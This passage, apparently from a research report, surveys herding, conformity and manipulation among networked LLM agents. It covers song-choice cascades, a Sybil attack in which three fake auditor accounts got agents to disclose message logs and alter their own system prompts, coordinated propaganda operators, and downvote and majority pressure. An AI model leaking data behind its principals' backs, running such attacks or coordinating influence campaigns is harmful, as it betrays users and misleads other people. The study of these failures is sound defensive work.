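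Suppose 15 per cent of people would choose the inferior option on their own, but 95 per cent of the first group happen to choose it. If the next group gives equal weight to its own taste and to the choices made so far, 55 per cent will choose it, halfway between 15 and 95. If the groups are the same size, the overall share drops to 75 per cent. In the third group, 45 per cent choose it, and the better option eventually takes the lead.

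Van de Rijt reanalysed six earlier experiments and found this pattern in all of them, including some famous as evidence of conformity. In Solomon Asch's studies from the 1950s, people said which of three lines matched another after hearing others all give the same wrong answer. They repeated the wrong answer 37 per cent of the time, far too seldom for the error to sustain itself. When one other person gave the right answer, the figure fell to 9 per cent.

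People correct a crowd's mistakes even when it would be rational to follow the crowd. In one of the reanalysed experiments, participants each saw a coloured ball and everyone's earlier guesses, then guessed which of two urns the ball had come from. Once several people have made the same guess, it is rational for every later player to ignore their own ball and copy that guess, even though it may be wrong. The participants gave their own ball more weight than was rational, which kept mistakes from spreading.

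To see whether agents do the same, Hashemi and colleagues split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half, ranked the songs by popularity in each, and compared both rankings with the one from the independent world. Among humans, the later ranking was closer to independent taste in 15 of 16 worlds. The average rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. Among agents, some worlds moved towards independent taste and others away from it, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero.

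A change near zero can mean different things, depending on how far a model's influence worlds had moved from its independent choices. GPT-5's already matched closely, so there was less to correct. Gemma 3 4B's had moved far away, so the lack of correction means that arbitrary early leaders stayed on top.

The agents' cascades may also be correcting too slowly to notice. Van de Rijt's example extends to people who choose one at a time and give the crowd a fixed weight w, between 0 and 1. The gap between an option's share and its independent appeal then shrinks roughly in proportion to n^−(1−w), where n is the number of choices so far. Suppose again that the inferior option has 95 per cent after 30 choices and an independent appeal of 15 per cent. With w at 0.5, its expected share falls to about 31 per cent by the 720th choice. With w at 0.9, it is still about 73 per cent. Hashemi and colleagues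 caution that their worlds may have been too short to show a correction. On a forum, a correction may come too late to prevent most of the damage, since most readers see a post while it is new.

Van de Rijt also assumes that people can find the unpopular option as easily as the popular one. The agents in the experiment could at least read all 48 titles, whereas a feed showing only the top-ranked posts would leave less opportunity for correction.

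### More capable models herd less

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, stayed closer to their independent choices. Non-reasoning models diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. Under strong influence, GPT-5 came close to the human level, while Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far as people did. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people under strong influence, but all 13 models were less predictable than people under weak influence.

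DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning mentioned the songs' popularity in every case, so reasoning doesn't make a model ignore the counts. Perhaps a reasoning model weighs the counts against the persona's tastes and the lyrics, while a simpler model just picks the songs with the highest counts, but the experiment did not test this.

Divergence also fell as intelligence scores rose. The rank correlation was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the second narrowly missed statistical significance. With only 13 models, it is hard to separate the effect of general capability from the effects of reasoning, size and training. GPT-4o scored only 11 but stayed much closer to its independent choices than DeepSeek-V3.1, which scored 21.

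The strongest models of late 2026 are more capable than any of the 13, so they will probably herd less when they choose songs from a list, but it is much less certain that they would be immune. The trend had already stopped among the top three models, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest score but matched its independent choices less closely than GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash did. Hashemi and colleagues expect susceptibility to fall on simple tasks like theirs, but warn that it could rise again if agents face harder tasks along with social pressure and incentives to conform. That warning is worth taking seriously because GPT-5.5 readily accepted false claims after talking to other agents in experiments by Yu and colleagues.

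In an open network, members choose which models to run. If many use small models to save money, those agents could start a cascade that more capable agents then see as a high vote count. Each world in the experiment used only one model, so it is unknown whether a minority of capable agents would stop such a cascade or join it.

### From songs to claims

Because an accusation on a forum is either true or false, agents might be harder to sway about it than about a song recommendation, which has no right answer. But this seems to depend on how sure they are. In *Herd Behavior*, Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) had a model answer multiple-choice questions, showed it a peer's answer and asked again. They measured the model's confidence by the probability it gave to its own answer. The model switched most often when that probability was low and it had also considered the peer's answer likely.

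When the peer gave the model's own second choice, the model switched on 69 per cent of questions from a global opinion survey, 58 per cent of very hard science questions, and only 9 per cent of easier ones. Being right did not protect the model from switching unless it was also confident. Agents that read a claim about a stranger's private conduct have little basis for confidence, so they may be as easy to sway as agents choosing between unfamiliar song titles.

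The form of the peer information matters too. When Cho and colleagues told the model only how many peers had chosen each answer, it seldom switched while most peers agreed with it, and switched much more often once most disagreed. It switched most often overall when the peers also gave reasons. The agents in Hashemi and colleagues' experiment saw only numbers and exchanged no messages. On a forum they would also read arguments, which could strengthen a cascade or give a sceptic the chance to break it. The agents also couldn't vote against a song, so the experiment can't show whether downvotes would have slowed an early leader.

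### Networks of people and agents

Many agents will act on platforms that people also use, where the agents' votes could influence human readers. *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion* (Hitz, Feng and colleagues, 2025) estimated this effect by measuring adoption thresholds. A threshold is the share of a person's friends who must adopt something before that person does. If a new app is 0.3 points less attractive than doing nothing, and having all one's friends on it adds 0.5 points, the threshold is 60 per cent. If it adds a full point, the threshold is 30 per cent.

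The researchers used two surveys in which 277 people had chosen between energy policies and 284 between messaging apps. Each option came with several features and the percentage of friends who supported or used it. The researchers gave the same choices to agents running on GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each agent stood in for one person, whose demographic details were in the prompt. In the policy survey, friends' support accounted for 13 per cent of the weight in people's choices, compared with 32 per cent for Gemini and 51 per cent for GPT-3.5. In both surveys, the agents tended to need a smaller share of friends to support or use an option before choosing it themselves.

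Hitz and colleagues then used the thresholds to simulate how a choice spreads through real friendship networks when agents replace some of the people. In one setup, GPT-3.5 agents replaced 20 per cent of the people, and a randomly chosen 1 per cent of members adopted at the start. Energy policies got 1.14 times as much support as in an all-human network, and messaging apps gained 2.22 times as many users.

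Those figures come from two old models, but the team has since extended the study to five. Век's *Как ИИ-агенты могут влиять на распространение идей в социальных сетях* (2026), a Russian news report, describes the extended version, published in *npj Complexity* on 6 November 2026. The agents again generally needed fewer examples of other people's choices than humans did, and across 155,520 simulations on 18 networks of American teenagers, choices spread further as the proportion of agents grew. As the newspaper points out, the researchers released no bots on real platforms. They asked the models survey questions and calculated how choices would spread from person to person.

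## Several accounts controlled by one attacker: fake auditors and a controlled test

A few early choices can start a cascade, and one party can make all of them under different names, using what are called Sybil accounts. Microsoft Research tested a simpler use of these accounts on the internal platform where it had staged the smear campaign. The attacker messaged agents privately, without votes or a public thread, and used three accounts to make a false story appear verified.

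### An audit that confirmed itself

The attacker, again called Alice, registered three agents under official-sounding names, which required only the standard sign-up. Each account told the victim about the same invented audit, in different words and at slightly different times. Each also named the other two as fellow auditors who could confirm it, so a victim that checked with either of them would get its answer from Alice.

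Microsoft Research reports that many agents complied without their principals' knowledge. One received messages from all three accounts within eight seconds and replied with a structured report that named five agents it had exchanged direct messages with, summarised each conversation and gave timestamps and message counts. Another worked through a checklist and disclosed earlier interactions. A third ran a function that added the attacker's text to its own system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives first. This is probably the most serious of the three outcomes, because altered instructions can affect everything the agent does afterwards.

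Some agents refused. One wrote that "a chorus is not a credential", and another called the approach "social engineering by consensus". They objected that three accounts may agree simply because one person wrote all the messages. Asking a second auditor is a sensible precaution if the agent finds that auditor itself, but here the attacker had supplied the list of people to ask. An agent could have got an independent answer by asking its own principal or the platform's operator.

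Microsoft Research doesn't say how many agents it targeted or what share of them complied. It also doesn't report a version of the test with a single auditor, so it is unclear how much the second and third accounts added. Agents on this platform often obeyed a lone stranger. In the relay-game test, all six handed over wallet data after one message. Some victims might therefore have sent the same records to one account with an official-sounding name.

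### What three witnesses are worth

Probability theory gives a standard for how much three agreeing messages ought to count. Suppose an agent starts with a 5 per cent belief that the audit is real, which is odds of 1 to 19. Suppose also that a witness is four times as likely to confirm a real audit as an invented one. This ratio is called the likelihood ratio, and each independent confirmation multiplies the odds by it:

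odds after three independent witnesses = 1/19 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64/19, or about 77 per cent

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the same rule in logarithms, so that the evidence from each agent adds up instead of multiplying. The rule holds only if the agents' reports are independent of one another once the truth is fixed. Alice's were not. After her first message, the other two were coming whether or not the audit existed, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. The three accounts count once:

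odds after three accounts of one party = 1/19 × 4 = 4/19, or about 17 per cent

An agent usually won't know whether one party runs all the accounts, but even a mild suspicion should change its answer a great deal. Suppose it puts the chance at 10 per cent. Suppose too that an independent witness would confirm a real audit 80 per cent of the time and an invented one 20 per cent of the time, and that a single party running all the accounts would do so at the same rates. The table shows how confident the agent should be that the audit is real if every account confirms it.

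| Confirming accounts | All independent | All one party | 10% chance of one party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 46% | 17% | 38% |
| 3 | 77% | 17% | 51% |
| 5 | 98% | 17% | 49% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 17% | 32% |

In the last column, extra accounts eventually make the story less believable. Ten honest witnesses would all confirm a real audit only about 11 per cent of the time, so perfect agreement among ten begins to suggest that one person controls them all. An agent that reasoned this way would be hard to deceive with extra accounts, whereas one that simply multiplied the evidence from each message would be almost certain of the audit after five messages.

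A reader may not be able to tell from the messages alone whether the witnesses are independent. Bara (2026) proves this for a simple case in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*. If two independent reporters, each right 70 per cent of the time, both say yes, a reader who began undecided should be 84.5 per cent confident. If the second report is a copy of the first, that confidence should be only 70 per cent. The reader sees the same two reports in both cases, so any single confidence level must be wrong by at least 7 percentage points in one of them.

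Bara also measured what happens when a system ignores the problem. A small language model read invented company memos and estimated each company's revenue. A formula then pooled the estimates as though they were independent and produced a range that should have contained the true figure 95 per cent of the time. The range contained it 94.0 per cent of the time with one estimate, but only 26.3 per cent of the time with 32 estimates from the same memo, because the range had become far too narrow. The number of estimates alone did not cause the drop, since the success rate was 92.7 per cent with 16 estimates from 16 separate memos, compared with 40.0 per cent with 16 estimates from one memo.

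A reader can correct for this if it knows how closely the reports' errors go together. Under Bara's model, m reports are worth

m / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Bara's estimates imply a ρ of about 0.81, partly because the memo itself could be off and partly because the same model tended to misread it in the same way. At that value, 32 reports are worth about 1.2, even with no attacker involved.

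Alice's changes of wording would make a common origin harder to spot. Bara tested software that estimates how many sources produced a set of reports by grouping similar ones. Altering how the reports were presented changed the number of groups by about 1.4 on average, while a fourfold change in the true number of sources changed it by only 0.04, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

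Access to the original evidence doesn't always help either. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes agents that drew conclusions from a shared feed. Their agreement looked like independent confirmation, although they had all read the same material. Acceptance of rumours stayed above 50 per cent both when the group decided by majority vote and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed the case.

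### How models respond to extra names

Whether a language model counts names or sources depends on the model. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) gave four models 80 false statements about invented people, so the models could not rely on prior knowledge. Each statement came with one or more reports from invented news outlets, and the model had to say whether the statement was true. The table gives the share of false statements that each model accepted.

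| Model | One report | Three copies, one outlet | Three copies, three outlets | Three wordings, three outlets | Three copies, three outlets, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 0% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 62% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 61% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

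Llama 3.2 did not accept a report repeated three times under one name, but it usually accepted the same text under three names. An attacker with several accounts would benefit from this. Explicitly telling the two smaller models that the reports shared a source made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly everything after a single report, so extra accounts would add little.

Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the false statements when it was told where the reports came from. It accepted every false statement that came in three different wordings, and still accepted 36 per cent when told in a note that these were rewrites of one story. Alice varied her wording and attached no such note.

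Acceptance was sometimes lower with ten identical reports than with three, falling to 44 per cent for Llama 3.2 and 50 per cent for phi4. All four models are much less capable than the best of late 2026, and the study can't show whether newer ones would check where a report came from without being prompted.

Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, found a weaker effect from adding names. They took questions that six small open-weight models had answered correctly, inserted six lines asserting a wrong answer, and asked again. When the lines named no speaker, the models abandoned 66.5 per cent of their correct answers, compared with 10.3 per cent when they were only asked to double-check. Attributing the lines to six numbered people lowered the figure from 66.5 to 57.4 per cent, while attributing them to a panel of expert professors raised it to 79.4 per cent.

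Most of the pressure therefore came from the assertion itself. In a separate test on two of the models, one named speaker overturned 51.3 per cent of right answers and six overturned 62.7 per cent, a difference of about 11 percentage points. In the main test, the expert panel added about 13 points over no speaker. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the official-sounding names may have helped Alice as much as the additional accounts did.

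Hu and Qu's results may differ from those of Metales and colleagues because of what the models already knew. Hu and Qu's models had worked out a correct answer before anyone contradicted them, whereas a model can learn about an invented person only from the reports. An agent that hears of an unfamiliar audit is closer to the second situation, in which extra names had more influence on some models.

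### One source against four in a matched test

An attacker with four accounts can usually post more and reach more readers than an attacker with one. If the four accounts persuade more agents, the reason may be that they look like four parties or that more agents see the message. Usman and Williamson (2026), in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, separated these explanations by fixing the number of times agents saw the attacker's posts. They preregistered the experiment, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis before looking at the results.

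Their simulator, PV-SST, put 12 honest agents in a discussion of one of four questions about platform policy, such as whether to label AI-generated content. Half began in favour and half against. In each of six rounds, every agent wrote a post of up to 180 characters, updated its position on a scale from −3 (strongly against) to +3 (strongly in favour), and voted on up to five other agents' posts. The experiment used seven open-weight models, each with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each combination of model, question and condition ran from four random starting points, for a total of 448 trials.

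In one attack condition, a single account wrote one post per round. From the second round on, every honest agent saw that account's post along with four posts by honest agents. In the other condition, four accounts each wrote their own version of the same argument, and the simulator rotated them so that each honest agent still saw one attacker post per round. Both attacks therefore made 60 impressions per trial, one for each of 12 agents in each of five rounds.

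The main measure was how far honest agents' positions moved in the attacker's direction. The researchers analysed the four smaller models, each from a different family, as a core panel and analysed the three larger models separately.

| Result | Core panel (95% interval) | Larger models (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra movement with four sources instead of one, in scale points | +0.057 (−0.009 to 0.125) | −0.040 (−0.113 to 0.035) |
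| Change in similarity of wording with a peer-ranked feed | +0.008 (0.004 to 0.012) | +0.011 (0.007 to 0.015) |
| Change in survival of opposing views with a peer-ranked feed, in percentage points | −3.9 (−6.8 to −1.6) | −1.0 (−3.1 to 0.4) |

Four sources were not reliably more persuasive than one. Both intervals in the first row include zero, and the two estimates have opposite signs. The result also failed a consistency test that the researchers had set in advance. The test required four sources to be more persuasive on at least three of the four questions in the core panel, but this happened on only two. One of the larger models, Qwen 3.5 9B, moved significantly less when the argument came from four accounts than when it came from one.

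The core panel's interval is narrow enough to rule out a large advantage in this setting. Its upper end, 0.125 points, is how much the average would change if one of the 12 agents moved by 1.5 points. However, in the results they report, Usman and Williamson compare the two attacks with each other, not with a feed that had no attacker. If neither attack moved the agents much, the number of accounts could not have made much difference.

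The other two rows come from trials without an attacker. Some agents saw only the question, while others also saw five posts from the previous round, ranked by likes. Agents that saw the posts ended up using more similar vocabulary, as measured on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives distinctive words more weight. The effect appeared in both panels and on all four questions, but it was small. It doesn't mean that the agents came to agree, since opponents can use the same words.

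The feed also reduced survival of opposing views, the share of agents that began on a chosen side of the question and were still on it at the end. The average drop across the core panel was 3.9 points, but about four-fifths of that came from one model, Qwen 3.5 4B, which fell 12.5 points. Gemma 4 E4B showed no drop, and the fall for the larger models was inconclusive.

Neither result isolates the effect of ranking, because agents in the comparison group saw no posts at all. Reading other agents' posts could have produced the same changes. Usman and Williamson propose adding a feed with the same posts in no particular order, which would show the effect of the likes.

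### Why extra accounts can still pay off

The fake auditors worked on many agents, yet four sources did no better than one in PV-SST, probably because the two attacks used their accounts differently. Alice's accounts were useful for false verification, since they arrived together, named one another and answered when victims checked. PV-SST did not test this. No honest agent saw two of the attacker's accounts in the same round, and agents had no way to ask one account about another.

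The tasks also differed. Agents in PV-SST already had a position on a policy question and heard an argument against it, while Alice's victims had no view on the audit and had to decide whether to comply with a request. Microsoft's platform ran on OpenAI's GPT models and PV-SST on much smaller open-weight ones, so neither result necessarily carries over to the other setting.

Other evidence suggests that the first attacker in a conversation has most of the effect. In factual discussions run by Huang and colleagues, two more attackers added much less than the first. Three attackers also wrote three times as many messages as one, so the increase could come from more exposure, more names or both. When the researchers paired one attacker with one ordinary agent, the attacker wrote half of all the messages instead of a tenth. In these pairs, 45.6 per cent of ordinary agents ended on the false answer,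 compared with 39.3 per cent in groups of ten, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A model of opinion change from sociology shows why returns can diminish. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, found that it closely fits discussions among language-model agents. In a simplified form, an agent updates its belief by the rule

new belief = g × initial belief + (1 − g) × average belief of its peers

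where g is its attachment to its initial belief. Take ten agents that all hear one another, with g at 0.1 for the honest ones. The honest agents start with no belief in a claim, at 0, and an attacker asserts it with full conviction, at 1, and never moves. The honest agents settle at 0.5 with one attacker and at 0.75 with three. The first attacker gains half the scale and the next two together gain a quarter. If the honest agents have no attachment to their initial belief, a single attacker eventually brings them all the way to 1. Abedini and colleagues conclude that one sufficiently stubborn and persuasive agent can take over a network, so an attacker doesn't always need several accounts.

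On a real platform, however, an attacker has to win the exposure that Usman and Williamson held fixed, and extra accounts can supply votes for this. Under Reddit's formula, going from one upvote to four offsets about 7.5 hours of a post's age. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists several uses of Sybil identities, including creating false consensus and manipulating reputation systems or any process that treats the number of agents as a signal. It also notes that an attacker can compromise other people's agents instead of registering new ones, much as Alice did in the smear campaign. Usman and Williamson warn that their result does not show that coordination is harmless, since real campaigns can gain reach, vary their arguments and target particular groups.

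### Accounts that promote one another

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025), a study from the University of Southern California, illustrates how coordinated accounts gain reach. The study simulated a network modelled on X with 50 agents, all running on Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were operators instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 were ordinary users with profiles based on real Twitter accounts, half of them sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed.

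The test had three versions. In the first, the operators knew only their goal. In the second, they also had a list of their teammates. In the third, they met privately every five rounds, reviewed how their posts had done and proposed tactics, which a separate agent condensed into a common plan. No human chose any of the operators' actions.

| Measure | Goal only | Goal and teammates | Joint planning |
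|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' re-shares that went to fellow operators | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Original posts containing the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Re-shares by ordinary agents per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Average number of posts in a chain that an operator started | 3.84 | 4.26 | 4.56 |

Even operators that didn't know their teammates mostly re-shared one another, probably because they were looking for posts that carried the same message. Giving operators a list of their teammates increased mutual promotion nearly as much as regular planning did. Some operators said they re-shared a post because teammates had already done so and another re-share would widen its audience. Ordinary agents also re-shared operators' posts more often, by 36 per cent when operators had a list of teammates and 59 per cent when they planned together. The number of comments ordinary agents wrote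 per operator post hardly changed, and the operators' audience became no more varied.

The study measured the spread of posts and a hashtag, not changes of opinion, and the researchers caution that using the hashtag doesn't imply support for the campaign. They ran each version only three times, with one model. The spontaneity of the coordination is also debatable. Orlando and colleagues write that the operators had no explicit guidelines for coordinating, but according to their appendix, the prompt with the list of teammates included explicit instructions for coordination. The joint-planning version also contained those instructions, which may partly explain why the two versions gave similar results. Ballon (2026) reports in USC's announcement, *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*, that a later run with 500 agents gave consistent results.

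### Warnings that spread the same way

Warnings against Alice's attacks also circulated on the same network. Microsoft Research observed one agent that gradually began to post frequent notices about suspicious content, although its system prompt contained only a general instruction to protect its principal's private data. Few agents did this, but other agents read their warnings, which began to influence how those agents responded.

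After the attacks set off a discussion on the forum, another agent wrote a manifesto about privacy that became one of the top posts. Other agents later echoed its language when they refused attacks that had previously succeeded, and new agents picked up the same norms before encountering any attack. Because the new agents could not have learned from being deceived, they are the best evidence that the posts themselves had an effect.

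Microsoft Research gives no refusal rates from before and after the manifesto, and it had no comparison network without a manifesto, so the size of the effect is unknown. An attacker could also promote a harmful norm the same way, for instance by advising agents to send all their security concerns to an account the attacker runs.

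## How downvotes and majorities silence dissent

The agent that objected to the smear on Microsoft's platform received more downvotes than upvotes. Such downvotes can hide an objection from other agents and cause its author to lose reputation or tools. They can also discourage agents that see the votes from voicing the same doubt.

These effects reinforce one another. Suppose 30 agents support an accusation and 20 reject it, each in one comment. If downvotes move 15 of the rejections to a part of the thread that agents don't read, a newcomer sees 30 comments in support and 5 opposed. The majority appears to be 86 per cent instead of 60, although no agent has changed its view. A newcomer with doubts sees few allies and may say nothing or join the accusers. The next objector then has even less support, gets more downvotes and loses more standing. If it loses access to tools as a result, it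 will also find it harder to gather evidence in the next dispute.

### Random votes on human forums

A comment with many downvotes may be a bad comment, so researchers have to assign votes at random to measure their effect. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor did this in *Social Influence Bias* (2013), using an unnamed news discussion site. Over five months, they gave 4,049 new comments an upvote and 1,942 a downvote, and left 95,290 alone, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*.

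The next person to see a comment with a planted upvote was 32 per cent more likely to upvote it too, and the comment's final rating was 25 per cent higher on average. Planted downvotes attracted further downvotes, MIT News reports, but other users added enough upvotes to outweigh them. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that some people followed a negative rating while others corrected it, and that the two responses cancelled out in the long run. The planted votes changed how often the same groups of users voted up and did not seem to attract a different kind of voter, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion.

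People don't always correct a downvote, though. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) reports a similar experiment on Reddit, in which a single random downvote lowered the average final score by 5.15 per cent for posts and 37.4 per cent for comments. The downvoted comments still scored significantly lower when the researchers left out the top 1 per cent, because a few very popular comments can distort such averages.

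Ranking may explain the different results. The site in the earlier experiment ordered comments by time alone, so a downvote didn't reduce how many people saw a comment. Reddit ordered comments by score, so after a downvote, fewer people who might have corrected the vote saw the comment. But the experiments also differed in other ways. For example, users of the earlier site could mark each other as friends, and some of the planted votes on Reddit arrived up to an hour after the comment. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the damage came from lost visibility.

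### The same test with agents

*OASIS* (2024), a simulator for social networks of up to a million agents, repeated the experiment with 3,600 agents running on Llama 3 8B. The agents read 116,932 real Reddit comments, each starting with one like, one dislike or neither. They could see a comment's score and like it, dislike it or do nothing. Comments that started with a like ended with scores close to those in the human experiment. Comments that started with a dislike ended with significantly lower scores than in the human experiment, because agents added dislikes or held back likes, whereas people had offset the initial dislike.

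That result comes from one small model that is more than two years old, and the people it was compared with voted on different comments on a different site. Lost visibility probably doesn't explain the gap, because the planted votes were on comments and the simulator's formula ranked posts.

For posts, that formula is very harsh on downvotes. Reddit's formula, as Miller gives it, subtracts the logarithm of a negative total. The version in *OASIS* instead applies the sign of the total to the time of posting:

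score = log₁₀(size of net votes) + sign of net votes × t / 45,000

For a post from late 2024, the time term is about 13,000. A new post therefore scores about 13,000 with one net upvote, 0 with no net votes, and about −13,000 with one net downvote. A single downvote on a new post puts it below every post without a negative total, however old. Under such a rule, one hostile vote could make an objection disappear from the feed.

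Herding on downvotes can also help agents reject false claims. In another test, up to 10,000 agents discussed 21,919 false statements, such as that the Battle of France took place in Seattle. In the largest group, agents who commented disagreed more strongly with posts that had started with a dislike, while an initial like made no difference. With only 100 agents, neither had a visible effect.

In a newer experiment, agents did not react to earlier votes. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 30 classic social experiments, including the one by Muchnik and colleagues. Twelve agents, one after another, read a comment in favour of longer library hours during exams. The comment started with a score of 0, +1 or −1. All twelve upvoted it every time, so the final scores were 12, 13 and 11.

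The benchmark tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Luna. An initial upvote made no difference to later votes in three-quarters of the runs. The remaining runs were evenly split between more upvotes and fewer. The benchmark doesn't score the downvote condition, so it's unclear how the models responded to a downvote.

In the library example, the model correctly predicted that a first upvote would lead people to add more, but its agents did not vote that way. Zheng and colleagues suggest that training teaches models to please users, and that this tendency carries over into voting. The task also left little room for an effect. If every agent upvotes a comment that starts at 0, an extra initial upvote cannot raise the rate. Hardly anyone would object to longer library hours, so a score of −1 gives an agent little reason to oppose them. The comments in *OASIS* were more varied,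 which left more room for scores to influence its agents' votes.

There is therefore little direct causal evidence on downvotes among agents, and most of it comes from one randomised simulation with an 8-billion-parameter model. Neither study tested what happens when downvotes reduce an author's reputation or access to tools. Agents on Moltbook rarely downvote, so observing them can't fill the gap either. In PV-SST, a feed ranked by likes slightly reduced the survival of opposing views in small models, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of the votes. Most other research on dissent among agents tests pressure from a visible majority, without any voting.

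### When a majority outweighs an agent's own leaning

The spiral of silence, a theory of public opinion from the 1970s, holds that people who think their view is unpopular keep it to themselves, which makes it look even rarer and silences others who share it. Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents*, looked for this pattern in groups of 100 agents that rated the same film in turn, from 1 to 10. Some versions gave each agent its own persona, and some showed each agent the average of all earlier ratings.

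Agents with neither personas nor the average rating gave positive ratings from the start, much like the readers who upvoted everything in the library test. With personas alone, opinions stayed mixed. With the average alone, ratings stayed close to the first few. A spiral appeared only when agents had both. Opinions were mixed at first, but once one side gained a small lead, that lead grew until the other side had almost disappeared.

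The same personas produced lasting disagreement when agents could not see the average, so seeing it must have suppressed some of the disagreement. But every agent had to submit a rating, so none could stay silent, and nobody asked what they would have said in private. The models were also small or old, and GPT-4o-mini was the only commercial one.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, worked out when a majority can hold a group against its own leaning. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, from cats or dogs to globalism or nationalism. In a typical run, 50 agents on the same model each held one of the two opinions. At each step, one agent saw a list of the others' opinions, without any reasons, and chose again. It had no memory of its own earlier choice. The chance that it chose the first opinion closely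 followed one curve for almost every model and topic:

chance = ½ × [1 + tanh(β × (m + h))]

Here m is the visible balance of opinion, from −1 if everyone else holds the second opinion to +1 if everyone else holds the first. The term h is the model's own leaning towards the first opinion, and β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to +1.

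In a model with β at 2 and a mild leaning of 0.2 toward the first opinion, an agent in an evenly split group chooses that opinion 69 per cent of the time. If 90 per cent of the group hold the second opinion, m is −0.8 and the chance drops to 8 per cent. That is less than the 10 per cent who still hold the first opinion, so the minority shrinks further. The group settles with about 94 per cent of agents holding the second opinion, despite the leaning toward the first. With a stronger leaning of 0.4, the chance would be 17 per cent and the minority would recover. At this value of β, the threshold is a leaning of about 0.27.

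A strong leaning could also explain why votes had no effect on the library comment. An agent that is almost certain to approve at any score will appear unaffected by votes, but the same model might follow the votes on a question where its leaning is weaker.

The share of opinion pairs in the range where a group can get stuck was more than 60 per cent for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent for a Gemini 2.5 Flash model and 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues call getting stuck in this way collective misalignment, meaning that the group settles on the opposite opinion to the one it would have reached from an even start. The term doesn't imply that the opinion is false or harmful.

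An attacker can change a group's opinion, and the change can last after the attacker leaves. When the researchers added 35 agents that never changed their opinion to 50 ordinary Gemma agents in a debate about gender self-identification, the group switched sides and did not switch back after the 35 were removed. On renewable energy, where the model's leaning was stronger, even 225 such agents had only a temporary effect. Adding 35 agents to a group of 50 is a large attack, but for some opinion pairs fewer than 10 per cent was enough.

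The agents respond to the opinions they can see, which may differ from those the group holds, so hiding objections could make agents less likely to dissent. In the example of 30 agents against 20, a model with β at 2 and no leaning would back the accusation 69 per cent of the time with every comment visible, and 95 per cent of the time with 15 of the objections hidden. De Marzo and colleagues did not test votes or rankings, so this calculation only illustrates how large the effect could be.

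They also found that more advanced models follow the majority more closely. Hashemi and colleagues found the opposite when agents chose songs. The difficulty of the question may matter more than the model's general ability. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), six models that could reliably solve the tasks alone gave in to the group 10.4 per cent of the time, far less often than people did in Asch's line experiments. But the models gave in most on the tasks they found hardest, and an accusation that an agent can't check is more like those tasks.

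### Private opposition, public agreement

People sometimes go along with a rule that most of them privately dislike because each thinks the others support it. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) tested for it in groups of 20 agents discussing a policy, such as a full return to the office. Instructions gave 16 agents a private belief against the policy and four a private belief in favour. Each agent stated its true view when asked privately before the discussion. Eight randomly chosen agents then spoke in each of two public rounds.

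An agent then announced that it had serious concerns and asked whether it was the only one. YS counted a cascade of dissent if public opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points over the next two rounds. Each model went through 100 scenarios. The opponents' prompts also described signs that most others supported the policy and told the opponents to share their thoughts while fitting in, so YS repeated the discussions without those two parts.

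| Model | Opponents who conformed in public | Conformed without the two prompts | Scenarios with a cascade of dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64% | 53% | 14% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79% | 89% | 15% |
| Qwen3 235B | 82% | 69% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 66% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 70% | 6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 84% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92% | 52% | 9% |
| Kimi-K2.7 | 94% | 92% | 0% |

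Between 64 and 94 per cent of the opponents conformed, and more than half still did so without the prompts. The instruction to fit in had a large effect on some models, notably Llama, and almost none on Kimi. The level of authority behind the policy made little difference, as a few casual remarks from peers produced about as much conformity as an order from those in charge.

YS counted both supportive and neutral statements as conformity, so an agent that "conformed" did not necessarily express support. A program classified the statements by keywords. In a check on GPT-4o-mini, it agreed with human readers 82 per cent of the time and found less conformity than they did. The bigger limitation is that the agents' private beliefs came from a prompt. An agent that keeps quiet about an assigned opinion may not behave like one that has reached a conclusion from evidence.

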